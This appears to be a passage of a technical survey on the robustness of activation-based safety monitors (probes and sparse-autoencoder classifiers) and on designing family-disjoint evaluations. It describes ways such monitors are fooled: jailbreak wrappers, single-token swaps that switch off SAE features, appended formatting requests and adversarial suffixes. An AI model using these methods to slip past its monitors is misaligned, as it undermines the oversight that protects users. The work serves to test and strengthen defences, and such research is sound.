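Each feature is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus an offset, cut off at zero, so it works much like a linear probe. But unlike a probe, which learns from labelled examples, an SAE learns only to rebuild activations. A person or a language model labels each feature afterwards by describing what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. If those texts all discuss bribery and all contain "bribe", the feature may get the label "bribery" whether it responds to the concept or to the word.

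### How much of an activation is the word itself

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how strongly activations reflect a word's form compared with its meaning. They compared activations at 407 words with several meanings across pairs of sentences. Some pairs used the same word in two unrelated senses, such as a financial bank and a river bank, and others used two synonyms. In Llama-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. Same-word pairs were also more similar than synonym pairs in the other eight models. The measurements come from inside the MLPs, so the proportions may differ in the residual stream that most probes read.

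The advantage of word form shrank with depth but did not disappear. Ait Hou and Hwa expressed it as a share of the difference between pairs with the same word and meaning and pairs with neither in common. In GPT-2, this share fell from 74% to 29% across the layers. Removing only 20 directions, at most 1% of the dimensions, cut the advantage by 37 to 51% in the two models they tested. A developer might be able to remove these directions before training a monitor, but Ait Hou and Hwa did not try this.

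The problem carries over to SAEs. Among the features active on these ambiguous words in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18 to 36% responded about equally to both senses. One had the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale" but fired on 232 of the words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". The label is clearly wrong, but the feature also fired on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't be detecting a particular word either. The 18 to 36% figure therefore probably overstates how many features detect token identity.

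Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, looked for such detectors by running common tokens and short token sequences through GPT-2 small with no other context. They estimate that 35 to 45% of the features in a public set of SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. One reason is that the activation at a token in a long text closely resembles the activation from that token alone. Another is that some short sequences occur over a million times more often than others in the training text, so an SAE can greatly lower its error by memorising the frequent ones.

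Their remedy adds a learned vector L(t) for each token t to the decoder:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec + L(t)

Because L(t) supplies the typical activation for the token, the features don't have to. In the resulting SAEs, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token. The researchers also scored the complexity of 20 features from each SAE, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for the standard design. They trained these SAEs only on GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B and did not test whether the features are more robust to paraphrase. Their longer blog post, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, adds that the last token's influence remains strong even in the later layers of Gemma 2B.

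### Why sparsity can favour a cue word

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that the sparsity penalty may itself favour words over meanings. Suppose texts containing step-by-step reasoning usually include the word "wait", which adds 1 to the activation along a single direction. The reasoning itself adds 0.2 along each of 100 other directions. The reasoning's combined contribution has length √(100 × 0.2²) = 2, twice that of the word.

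If the SAE has one feature per direction, the best value for each feature is the activation's component along that direction minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the feature for "wait" keeps a value of 0.7, while all 100 features for the reasoning drop to zero, even though the reasoning is the larger signal. In this model, reasoning varies freely from text to text. If reasoning often takes similar forms, an SAE could learn a feature for each form and lose less of the signal.

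Ma and colleagues then tested real SAEs on six language models. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. When they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into the web text, 45 to 90% of the features became measurably more active, including those with only small increases. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, 23 to 66% of features showed a large increase.

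They examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, wrote texts that contained no reasoning but activated each feature. It also paraphrased reasoning texts until the feature fell below 5% of its highest activation. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. However, Gemini could try up to ten times per feature and build on its earlier results, so the experiment shows that such paraphrases exist but doesn't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase would lower a feature's activation this far. Ma and colleagues did not test a linear probe, which might also fail.

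### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained one classifier on SAE features and another on raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They presented this work, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, as preliminary. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into encodings such as base64, the feature-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. But on prompts written by people, the raw-activation classifier did slightly better in the larger of their two models.

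The SAE features also helped the researchers find a shortcut. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on requests for academic formatting, such as a 2,000-word limit or headers in italics. In the machine-generated training data, such requests appeared mostly in harmless prompts. When the researchers appended each of three formatting requests separately to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers rated almost all of the results as harmless, so the one built on the SAE was just as easy to fool. Adding a polite thank-you had much less effect.

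The shortcut probably contributed to the 0.96 as well, since a request for italics can survive translation. The formatting feature was active in 10 to 15% of the translated and encoded prompts, again mostly harmless ones, and performance on these prompts fell when the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier. The researchers had also trained the SAE on extra biology text, which may have given the feature-based classifier another advantage unrelated to sparsity.

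### Replacing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) later tested a much smaller change in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They replaced one word of a text with a synonym and compared the most active features before and after. Across five SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, only 66 to 73% of these features stayed the same. But none of the strongest features, which a monitor would be most likely to use, switched off.

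The test may make those strong features look steadier than they are. Li and colleagues read the activations at the end of an added phrase, "The previous sentence is about", which prompts the model to summarise the text. Reading at the replaced word would probably show larger changes. A feature can also lose most of its strength without switching off, and a monitor with a threshold well above zero would then miss it.

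Deliberately chosen replacements did far more damage. Li and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the most disruptive token, and could switch off about 90% of the selected features in Gemma-2-9B by changing a single token. Linear probes on the raw activations were barely affected, with a miss rate at most 4.5 percentage points higher on the altered texts than on the originals. This comparison favours the probes, though, because the tokens were chosen to disrupt the SAE. An attacker who targeted the probe directly might find tokens that defeat it.

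### Features that stay silent on particular words

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE feature can miss examples of its concept even without an attacker. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature fired on most words that start with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead and also encoded that the word starts with S. The paper calls this feature absorption, because the specific feature absorbs part of the general one.

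Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for "short". The activation for "short" is p + c. If the SAE uses one feature for each direction, both have the value 1, and the penalty is 2λ. A single feature with the direction (p + c)/√2 and a value of √2 reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 1.41λ. The SAE therefore has a lower loss if its "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short".

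The same could happen to a monitor that relies on a "financial crime" feature. Bribery is always a financial crime, so a feature for "bribe" could absorb the general one, and the monitor would then miss an obvious word. A linear probe on the raw activations does not have this problem, because p + c has the same component along p however the SAE splits it. A classifier that combines many features can also compensate by weighting the "bribe" feature, but only if "bribe" appears in its training data.

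Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no SAE's first-letter features matched a linear probe. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, describes a feature that fires on 95% of tokens starting with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. Gaps like this are easy to miss with a small test set.

Changing the SAE's size or sparsity does not reliably reduce absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. In the sparsest standard SAEs, the main features for a letter fired on only 9 to 70% of its tokens, and no other feature made up for the rest. All these measurements concern first letters, which are easy to label automatically, so they don't show how often absorption affects features for harmful topics.

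### Waiting for the last piece

Some concepts have no single token that a feature or probe could respond to. Suppose a tokenizer splits "bribe" into "bri" and "be". "Bri" could also begin "bring" or "brick", and the activation there can't reflect the "be" that follows, so the model can at most guess the word from what came before.

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan et al.) used a classifier to separate real words from shuffled pieces of words. In Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was 89% when it read the last piece and 61% when it read the second-to-last, where guessing would give 50%.

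Even at the last piece of a split word, the model needs a few layers to assemble the whole word. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama-2-7B had mostly reassembled two-piece words by the third of its 32 layers and six-piece words by the seventh. A third piece added about three layers, but each further piece added less than one, because the middle pieces pass on information from the first piece in parallel. A probe on a very early layer might therefore recognise "bribe" when it is a single token but miss it when it is split into four pieces.

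Reassembly can also fail. Kaplan and colleagues tested words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer normally splits into several tokens, and could not recover 23% of them from the last token at any layer, although the model may hold some of these words in a form their method can't read. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe to predict from an early layer whether reassembly would succeed, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97 on words in ordinary sentences. A monitor could use such a probe to flag words that the model has probably not recognised. But the 0.97 was measured on the clearest fifth of successes and the clearest fifth of failures, and intermediate cases would be harder.

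Phrases raise the same difficulty across more tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* cites earlier evidence that models combine names such as "Beats Music" into one subject in their early layers. An idiom such as "greased the inspector's palm" may take more layers to combine, but these studies did not measure idioms.

Features for the individual tokens can't replace a feature for the whole phrase, because they also fire on unrelated text. A feature that detects "greased" would fire on repair manuals, and one that detects "palm" would fire on holiday brochures. A probe that reads the end of the message, or pools over all of it, can use information from the whole phrase.

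### Scores that fade before the end

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied how probes that read only the last token can fail. Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then wrapped harmful requests from SORRY-Bench in jailbreak text to make 900 prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts flagged. It includes XSTest's prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless, to check for false alarms. The "whole sequence" method is explained below.

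| Model | Plain harmful, last token | Jailbreak, last token | Jailbreak, whole sequence | XSTest harmless, last token | XSTest harmless, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 98.1 | 23.0 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 97.0 | 32.5 | 15.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 97.0 | 36.0 | 6.0 |

Doda applied the probes at every token to test whether they could have detected the missed requests earlier in the text. Doda found the original request word for word in 87 of the 250 jailbreak prompts that the Llama probe had missed. In these 87 prompts, the probe's highest score within the request averaged 0.998, but its score at the last token averaged only 0.174. The other two models showed the same pattern. Doda concludes that evidence of harm was present at the request but that the probe could no longer detect it at the last token.

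A high score at some token doesn't necessarily show that the probe detected harm there. When Doda used the highest score anywhere in the prompt, the probes flagged every jailbreak prompt but also every harmless XSTest prompt. For Llama, the highest score in those harmless prompts also averaged 0.998. Doda had trained the probes only on last tokens, so their scores at other positions may mean little. Comparing the harmful requests with harmless passages of the same length inside the same jailbreak text would show how much the evidence fades.

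The whole-sequence method uses the order of the activations. It compresses each activation to 64 numbers and fits two statistical models of how these numbers change from token to token, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. A prompt's score is the average log-likelihood ratio per token, which is positive if the model fitted to harmful prompts fits better. This method caught 90 to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, and it raised fewer false alarms on XSTest.

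However, Doda's test contains no harmless requests inside jailbreak text, so the method could be responding to the elaborate framing, as one probe tested by Mishra and colleagues apparently did. It could also be responding to length, because XSTest's prompts are short questions, and the longer ones among them tended to score higher (rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48).

### Concepts concentrated in a few tokens

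Max pooling can work well if the threshold suits it. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every token for a concept and counted only the most extreme scores as evidence that the concept was present. If one such token is enough, this amounts to max pooling with a high threshold. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on three collections of text and one of photographs. The model processes patches of each photograph as tokens too. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of positives that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

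| Collection | Last token | Mean over tokens | Most extreme tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| COCO (photographs) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Most tokens that belong to a concept score no higher than unrelated ones, so including them adds noise. Detection got worse when Goldberg and colleagues lowered the threshold to include more than the top 5 to 10% of the concept's own tokens.

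They trace this concentration to attention heads that read and write along a concept's direction. In their simplified model, a token with score s_i is updated to

s_i′ = s_i + λ(α_i1 s_1 + α_i2 s_2 + …)

where λ is now the strength of the head, and the attention weight α_ij is proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j). High-scoring tokens therefore attend mostly to other high-scoring tokens. Take 20 tokens, one with a score of 2, one with a score of 1 and 18 with a score of 0, and set λ and γ to 1. After one layer, the scores are 3.46, 1.62 and 0.15. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.84, and the gap between the second token and the rest from 1 to 1.47. After many layers the top scores would become relatively similar again, but real models seem to stop before that point. The formula also lets tokens attend to later ones, which the language models discussed here don't allow.

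The threshold explains part of the contrast with Doda's result. If each token of a harmless text had an independent 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 100-token text would have an 87% chance of containing at least one such token. A threshold that works at one position is therefore far too low for the maximum over a whole text. But a higher threshold alone might not have fixed Doda's Llama probe, whose highest scores averaged 0.998 on both the harmless prompts and the located harmful requests. The probe would probably also need training with max pooling to learn to give low scores to misleading tokens in the middle of harmless texts.

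## How to build a family-disjoint evaluation

A monitor can pass a test of rewording because its training data included the same incident in other words, or the same words about another incident. Preventing this takes two rules, which papers often confuse. The item-group rule keeps a source example and all its paraphrases, translations and character variants on one side of the split between training and test data, so the test measures whether the monitor can handle new incidents. The family rule keeps a whole set of wordings out of training, such as everything in Spanish or every text that uses "kickback", so the test measures whether the monitor can handle new wordings.

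The word "family" causes some of the confusion. *PIDS-Bench* keeps each attack and its disguised versions in the same partition and calls this a "seed-family" split. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, splits by "trap family", meaning variants of one question. Both splits separate groups of related items rather than types of wording, so a detector can pass either test after training on every type of wording in it.

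*The Model's Tell* (2026), which studies how to detect attempts to extract confidential text from a model's context, has separate tests for new content with familiar attack templates, familiar content with new templates, and new content with new templates. Comparing the results shows whether new content, new templates or the combination lowers the score.

### Two detectors that understand nothing

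Suppose the company with the bribery monitor collects 100 incidents and writes each one in ten ways. This gives ten families of 100 positive examples each. Every message contains the incident's invoice number, which stays the same in translation and paraphrase.

The table shows the share of positive test messages that two crude detectors would catch. The word list stores every expression for bribery in the positive training examples and flags any message that contains one. The invoice list does the same with invoice numbers.

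| How the company splits the data | Word list | Invoice list |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 100% |
| By item group | 100% | 0% |
| By family | 0% | 100% |
| By both | 0% | 0% |

A random split puts 800 messages in the training set and 200 in the test set. All ten families appear in training, and so does almost every test incident in different wording, so both detectors look perfect. The item-group split reveals the failure of only the invoice list, and the family split reveals the failure of only the word list. In practice, the word list might catch a few messages from an unseen family, for example if a slang message also contained "kickback".

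Applying both rules reduces the usable data. To test the Spanish family, the company can train on 80 incidents in the nine other families, which is 720 messages, and test on the other 20 incidents in Spanish. The remaining 260 messages go unused because each shares its incident with one set and its family with the other. Five such runs, each testing a different 20 incidents, cover all 100 Spanish messages.

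A family-disjoint test keeps the concept in training and removes only some of its wordings. Leaving out bribery altogether would test something else. If the company trained a monitor on fraud and embezzlement and tested it on bribery, the monitor might miss even plain descriptions of bribery because it had never learned to count bribery as a financial crime. The choice of what to leave out can make a large difference to the results. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the probe caught 71% of their harmful requests. It caught 45% when both were left out, along with the type of attack they represent.

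### Writing the items and drawing the groups

The first step is to list the concepts the monitor should detect and the ways people express them. It helps to write every incident in every family, so that the families differ in wording but not in content. *Beyond AUROC* shows the value of this matching. It tested MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, on 850 harmful requests. Each request was tested with and without an adversarial suffix, which is text an attacker adds to get past the model's safety training. On Llama-3-8B, MTK caught 96.9% of the requests without the suffix and 0.7% with it. Because the requests were the same, the suffix must have caused the drop. On Vicuna-7B, MTK caught only 6.7% even without the suffix, so the suffix explains little there.

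Each item group should contain the original, all its variants and its harmless counterpart. Mishra and colleagues also put near-duplicates in the same group. Any further grouping depends on what repeats in the data. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of classifiers that judge model replies, had 16 models answer every question, so it kept all replies to a question together. It used StratifiedGroupKFold, a standard routine that keeps groups intact while giving each fold a similar share of harmful examples. *DriftNet* (2026), which detects attacks in recordings of AI agents, separated task templates because they were the most repetitive part of its data.

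One message may belong to several families, so the company can label each message by vocabulary, language, script and transformation. For example, "brіbe" with a Cyrillic і belongs to both a vocabulary family and a lookalike-character family. If the test is about lookalike characters, ordinary "bribe" should stay in the training set, because the test measures whether the monitor recognises a familiar word with substituted characters. To test the word "bribe" itself, the company must remove both the ordinary and lookalike spellings from the training set.

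The harmless examples also need to be split by family. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector still caught 99.98% of the attacks with no false alarms. This may not reflect real generalisation, because the harmless prompts in training and test came from a random split of one pool. A detector that had learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else would have scored just as well. The lookalike experiments showed that translating and disguising the harmless messages in the same way as the harmful ones removes this shortcut.

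### Zero overlap on paper

Data can leak between training and test sets even when they have no family in common. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that reads a message in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and judges how urgently the patient needs care. The classifier is not an activation monitor, but its data problems apply equally to one. A program generated the first version of the data, a million messages in four languages, by inserting 184 phrases about symptoms into templates.

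Bayizere held out whole families of these messages and recorded the overlap with the training data:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Families in both training and test data | 0 |
| Test messages that appear word for word in training | 0 |
| Test messages built on a phrase that appears in training | 114,321 of 114,321 |

The phrase determined the label, and the templates only changed the words around it. A classifier could therefore have labeled every test message correctly by memorizing phrases. The project's software had logged the phrase overlap on its own line from the start, but nobody read that line because the two checks people did read were both zero.

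To check for overlap, the company can find the longest run of words in each test message that also occurs in a positive training example. The search should ignore capitals and punctuation. Bayizere's audit at first failed to match many phrases to their own messages because the program had removed the full stop at the end of the phrase. A phrase contained in a longer one also counts as overlap, since a classifier trained on the longer phrase has also been trained on the shorter one.

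The audit has to cover tokens and character sequences as well as phrases. English "corruption" and Spanish "corrupción" both begin with "corrup", which a tokenizer might turn into the same token. "Inspector" also appears in both languages, but it gives no clue to the label if it is equally common in the bribery messages and the harmless ones. The company should look for shared tokens that are much more common in one class, and either remove the messages containing them or merge the two families.

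Software can't find every item group. In the second version of Bayizere's data, a patient's description of a fever with a rash and a relative's description of the same symptoms had a word overlap of 0.40, far below the 0.85 that the project used to identify near-duplicates. Of the 61 symptoms written from both points of view, 60 had their two versions placed in separate groups, though the published code can no longer reproduce this count. Bayizere solved this by using the writers' own record of which phrases described the same symptom. The company should likewise give each incident an identifier when someone first writes it, and keep that identifier on every later paraphrase and translation.

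Freezing the final split prevents anyone from quietly adjusting it after seeing the results. *PIDS-Bench* publishes each file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Researchers who can't write their own families can treat each existing dataset as a family. Fomin used this method, called leave-one-dataset-out testing, on prompt attacks. With 18 datasets, it requires up to 18 probes, each trained with a different dataset held out. A logistic regression probe takes only minutes to train.

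The drop in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912, described earlier, was for Llama-3.1-8B. The drop was about as large for Gemma-3-27B (0.999 to 0.920) and about twice as large for two small Qwen models. Official test sets didn't reveal the problem. The pooled AUROC on the six datasets that have one was 0.997, because the test examples came from the same sources as the training data. For one dataset, accuracy on the official test set was 94.5%, but it was 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out of training.

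Leaving out a whole dataset is much better than a random split, but one wording family can span several datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, share vocabulary and style, so leaving out one may keep its wordings in training. Datasets also differ in topic, length and format, and we can't tell from a drop in accuracy which of these caused it. Fomin acknowledges that the method understates the drop when the datasets were built in similar ways.

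Leave-one-dataset-out testing can also leak test examples into training. Fomin's audit found that 10.5% of examples, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. When one dataset is held out, the copies in the other datasets stay in training, although the paper states that this method eliminates the leak. The false-alarm rates on the harmless datasets may therefore be too low. Removing the copies before splitting the data would fix this.

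Eleven of the 17 datasets in the main results contain only one class, so an AUROC can't be computed for them on their own. David and Fomin partly solved this by comparing each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless prompts. This gives an AUROC for each of the nine datasets, out of their 13, that contain malicious prompts, and makes those scores easier to compare. Datasets with only harmless prompts still have no AUROC, and differences in style between a dataset and the pool can still raise a probe's score.

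### Choosing the layer and the threshold

A test family stops being unseen once its results influence the monitor. This mistake is easy to make when choosing a layer. On BIPIA, a collection of hidden instructions in emails, code and tables, Fomin's probe reached an accuracy of 63% at layer 31 and 7% at layer 19. A researcher who tried several layers and reported the best would have tuned the probe to BIPIA. Fomin avoided this for Llama by using the final layer by default, but chose the layer and token position for the other main models by accuracy on the left-out datasets, so those models' scores are somewhat inflated.

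The company can choose the layer by repeating the procedure inside the training data. When Spanish is the test family, it leaves out each of the nine other families in turn, trains a probe at every layer on the remaining eight, and scores each probe on the family it left out. It then picks the layer with the best average score, trains a final probe there on all nine families, and applies it to Spanish. With 32 layers and ten test families, this means training 32 × 9 × 10 = 2,880 small classifiers plus ten final ones. The company can store the activations, so the language model has to process each message only once.

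The threshold should also come from data outside the test family. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) applies one fixed threshold to several datasets of prompt attacks, as a deployed detector would have to. Resetting the threshold for each family would hide threshold shift, though the company can report those results separately to show how much lost performance recalibration could recover.

The harmless messages used to set the threshold should resemble real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* set a linear probe's threshold to allow 5% false alarms on Dolly's tidy instructions. On messages from real chatbot users, the probe raised false alarms on 12 to 20%, depending on the language model. Small errors in the threshold can also greatly change how many attacks a monitor catches. On Llama-2-7B, MTK caught 11% of attacks with one kind of suffix at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The company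 should therefore report the measured false-alarm rate alongside the target.

### Text-only baselines

A high score on an unseen family can mean that the monitor understands the message, or that the split still contains a clue. Four simple classifiers help to tell these apart, provided the company trains and tests them on exactly the same splits as the probe:

- a word counter, which reveals shared vocabulary;
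- a classifier on character sequences, which also picks up related spellings and mixed alphabets;
- a classifier that uses only length;
- a classifier on sentence embeddings, which shows how much a small text encoder can do without the language model's activations.

If the word counter catches 60% of the Spanish messages after training without Spanish, the classes differ in something besides meaning that the audit missed. If the sentence-embedding classifier does as well as the probe, the company gains no accuracy from reading activations, though the probe may still generalise.

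The length check can show that a test is flawed. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* tested probes that look for malicious text planted in web pages and tool outputs. The probes had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier given only four numbers had an AUROC of 1.000 in both cases. The numbers were the step in the task, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and the difference in length from the version without an attack. That difference was zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attack, so it was enough to separate them. A deployed monitor could not use this classifier because it would have no clean version to compare with, but the result shows that the test examples differ in length as well as in content. Padding the clean prompts with harmless text as long as the attack would remove the length difference.

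### One row for each family

An average over families can hide a complete failure on one of them. In *Beyond AUROC*, a linear probe on Llama-3-8B had an average AUROC of 0.938 across twelve families of jailbreaks. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 68% of attacks on average but none in one of the suffix families. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. David and Fomin found that adding a request to read the message carefully changed their Llama probe's average AUROC by only 0.4 points, but the AUROC on one dataset fell from 83% to 63% while others improved.

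The next table gives invented results for the bribery monitor. The company tested the monitor on each family after training it without that family, and aimed for 1% false alarms.

| Family | Example | Bribery caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bribe" and related forms | a bribe | 96% | 1% |
| Kickbacks | a kickback | 93% | 1% |
| Legal terms | an undue advantage | 88% | 3% |
| Spanish | un soborno | 85% | 2% |
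| Lookalike characters | a brіbe | 79% | 14% |
| Spaces inside words | a bri be | 74% | 9% |
| Slang | a bung | 71% | 2% |
| Description only | £500 to pass the wiring | 64% | 1% |
| Idioms | greased his palm | 58% | 1% |
| Bengali | ঘুষ | 22% | 0% |

The average detection rate is 73%, but the monitor misses most bribery in Bengali. The result for lookalike characters is also worse than it seems, because the monitor flags 14% of harmless messages altered the same way. It may be responding partly to the mixed alphabets.

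The lowest score in such a table tends to be lower than that family's true detection rate. Suppose the true rate were 80% in all ten families. With 100 independent messages in each, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 74% by chance alone. A rate of 22% is far below what chance would explain, but a family at 72% might be no worse than the others. The company could retest the worst family with new messages.

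### A thousand messages that count as 64

Messages in the same family tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand unrelated messages. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to account for this with the design effect, a formula from survey statistics. If each family has m messages and the correlation between results in the same family is ρ, then

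design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = total messages / design effect

A test set with 20 families of 50 messages and a within-family correlation of 0.3 has a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. Its effective sample size is 1000/15.7, or about 64. If the monitor catches 80% of the messages, the 95% confidence interval is about 70 to 90% with this effective sample size, compared with about 78 to 82% if all 1000 messages are treated as independent.

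Doubling the messages per family to 100 raises the effective sample size only from 64 to 65, whereas doubling the number of families to 40 raises it to 127.

A correlation of ρ = 0.3 is realistic. When each result is a hit or a miss, ρ is roughly the variance of the families' detection rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. Applying this formula to MTK's results in *Beyond AUROC* gives about 0.3 to 0.4 on each of the four language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407.

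Demonstrating high reliability takes even more families. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 independent trials without a failure. With 50 messages per family and a within-family correlation of 0.3, the equivalent of 299 independent trials would take about 94 families.

In an extreme case, one evaluation set from Bayizere's second dataset had 17,942 messages but only nine distinct sentences, four of which described critical cases. If the classifier misclassified one of those four, it would miss about a quarter of the critical messages, however many copies the set contained. Bayizere calculated that showing a detection rate above 91% would take at least 365 distinct critical sentences, assuming a true rate of 95%. The project's software therefore did not report results for that set.

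The company can calculate a confidence interval using clustered standard errors, which widen the interval according to how closely results within a group agree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for related questions, including translations of one question. They are less reliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum and notes that with 11 to 20, a test that should have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12%.

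For ten families of equal size, a simpler method is to treat the ten detection rates as ten observations. The rates in the table have a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so the standard error of their average is 21.7/√10, or 6.9 points. With ten observations, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the average, which gives 73% plus or minus about 16 points. This interval describes how the monitor might do on other families only if the ten are a fair sample of them. The company chose its families deliberately, so the rates for individual families are more trustworthy than the average.

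### Training on every known wording

The final monitor should train on all ten families, since a company has no reason to leave Spanish, for example, out of its training data. But that leaves no family for testing how the monitor will handle an eleventh. The probes trained on nine families provide an estimate, although they are weaker monitors than the one the company will deploy.

The company can measure both situations on the same test messages. It trains one probe on 720 messages from the nine other families and another on 720 messages from all ten, using the same 80 incidents for each. It then tests both probes on the 20 remaining incidents in Spanish. The second probe's result estimates performance on a known wording, and the gap between the two results shows how much the monitor depends on having seen that wording in training. The training sets are the same size because the second probe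 might otherwise do better just from having more data.

Adding examples of a known type of wording can greatly improve detection of that type. *Beyond AUROC* replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored harmful examples with suffix attacks that were not in the test. On Llama-3-8B, the share of suffix attacks caught rose from 0.2% to 100%. Using ordinary harmful examples as the replacements had no effect.

The change that improved detection of suffix attacks also lowered average detection of the other eleven families, from 78.5% to 72.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 56.3% to 49.2% on Vicuna-7B. On Mistral-7B, detection of suffix attacks itself fell from 44% to 32%, and detection of the others fell from 47% to 10%. MTK classifies a prompt by its position among stored examples, so a linear probe may not have the same trade-off. A company should still rerun the tests on every family after adding a new one, including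 those it thought it had already fixed.

### Where one family ends

Families have no natural boundaries. "Kickback" and "bribe" could be two families or one, and Spanish could be its own family or share one with Portuguese. Narrow families usually make a test easier, because close variants of the tested wording stay in the training set.

Holding out a broader family doesn't always make the test harder. When Fomin left LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, out of training, the probe classified 71% of it correctly. Leaving out two other datasets of hidden instructions as well raised accuracy on LLMail by 10 points. Fomin attributes the gain to removing confusing training examples.

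A researcher who tries several ways of grouping messages into families could pick the one with the most flattering result. Fixing the families before training prevents this, as does publishing the messages with their labels so that others can regroup them. Basing families on changes that happen in real use, such as a switch of language or text copied from a badly converted document, also helps, because the results are then useful in practice even if the boundaries between families are debatable.

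Where the right boundary is unclear, the company can test at two levels. It might first leave Bengali out of training to see whether a monitor trained on English and Spanish can handle a third language, then leave out Spanish as well to see whether training in English is enough.
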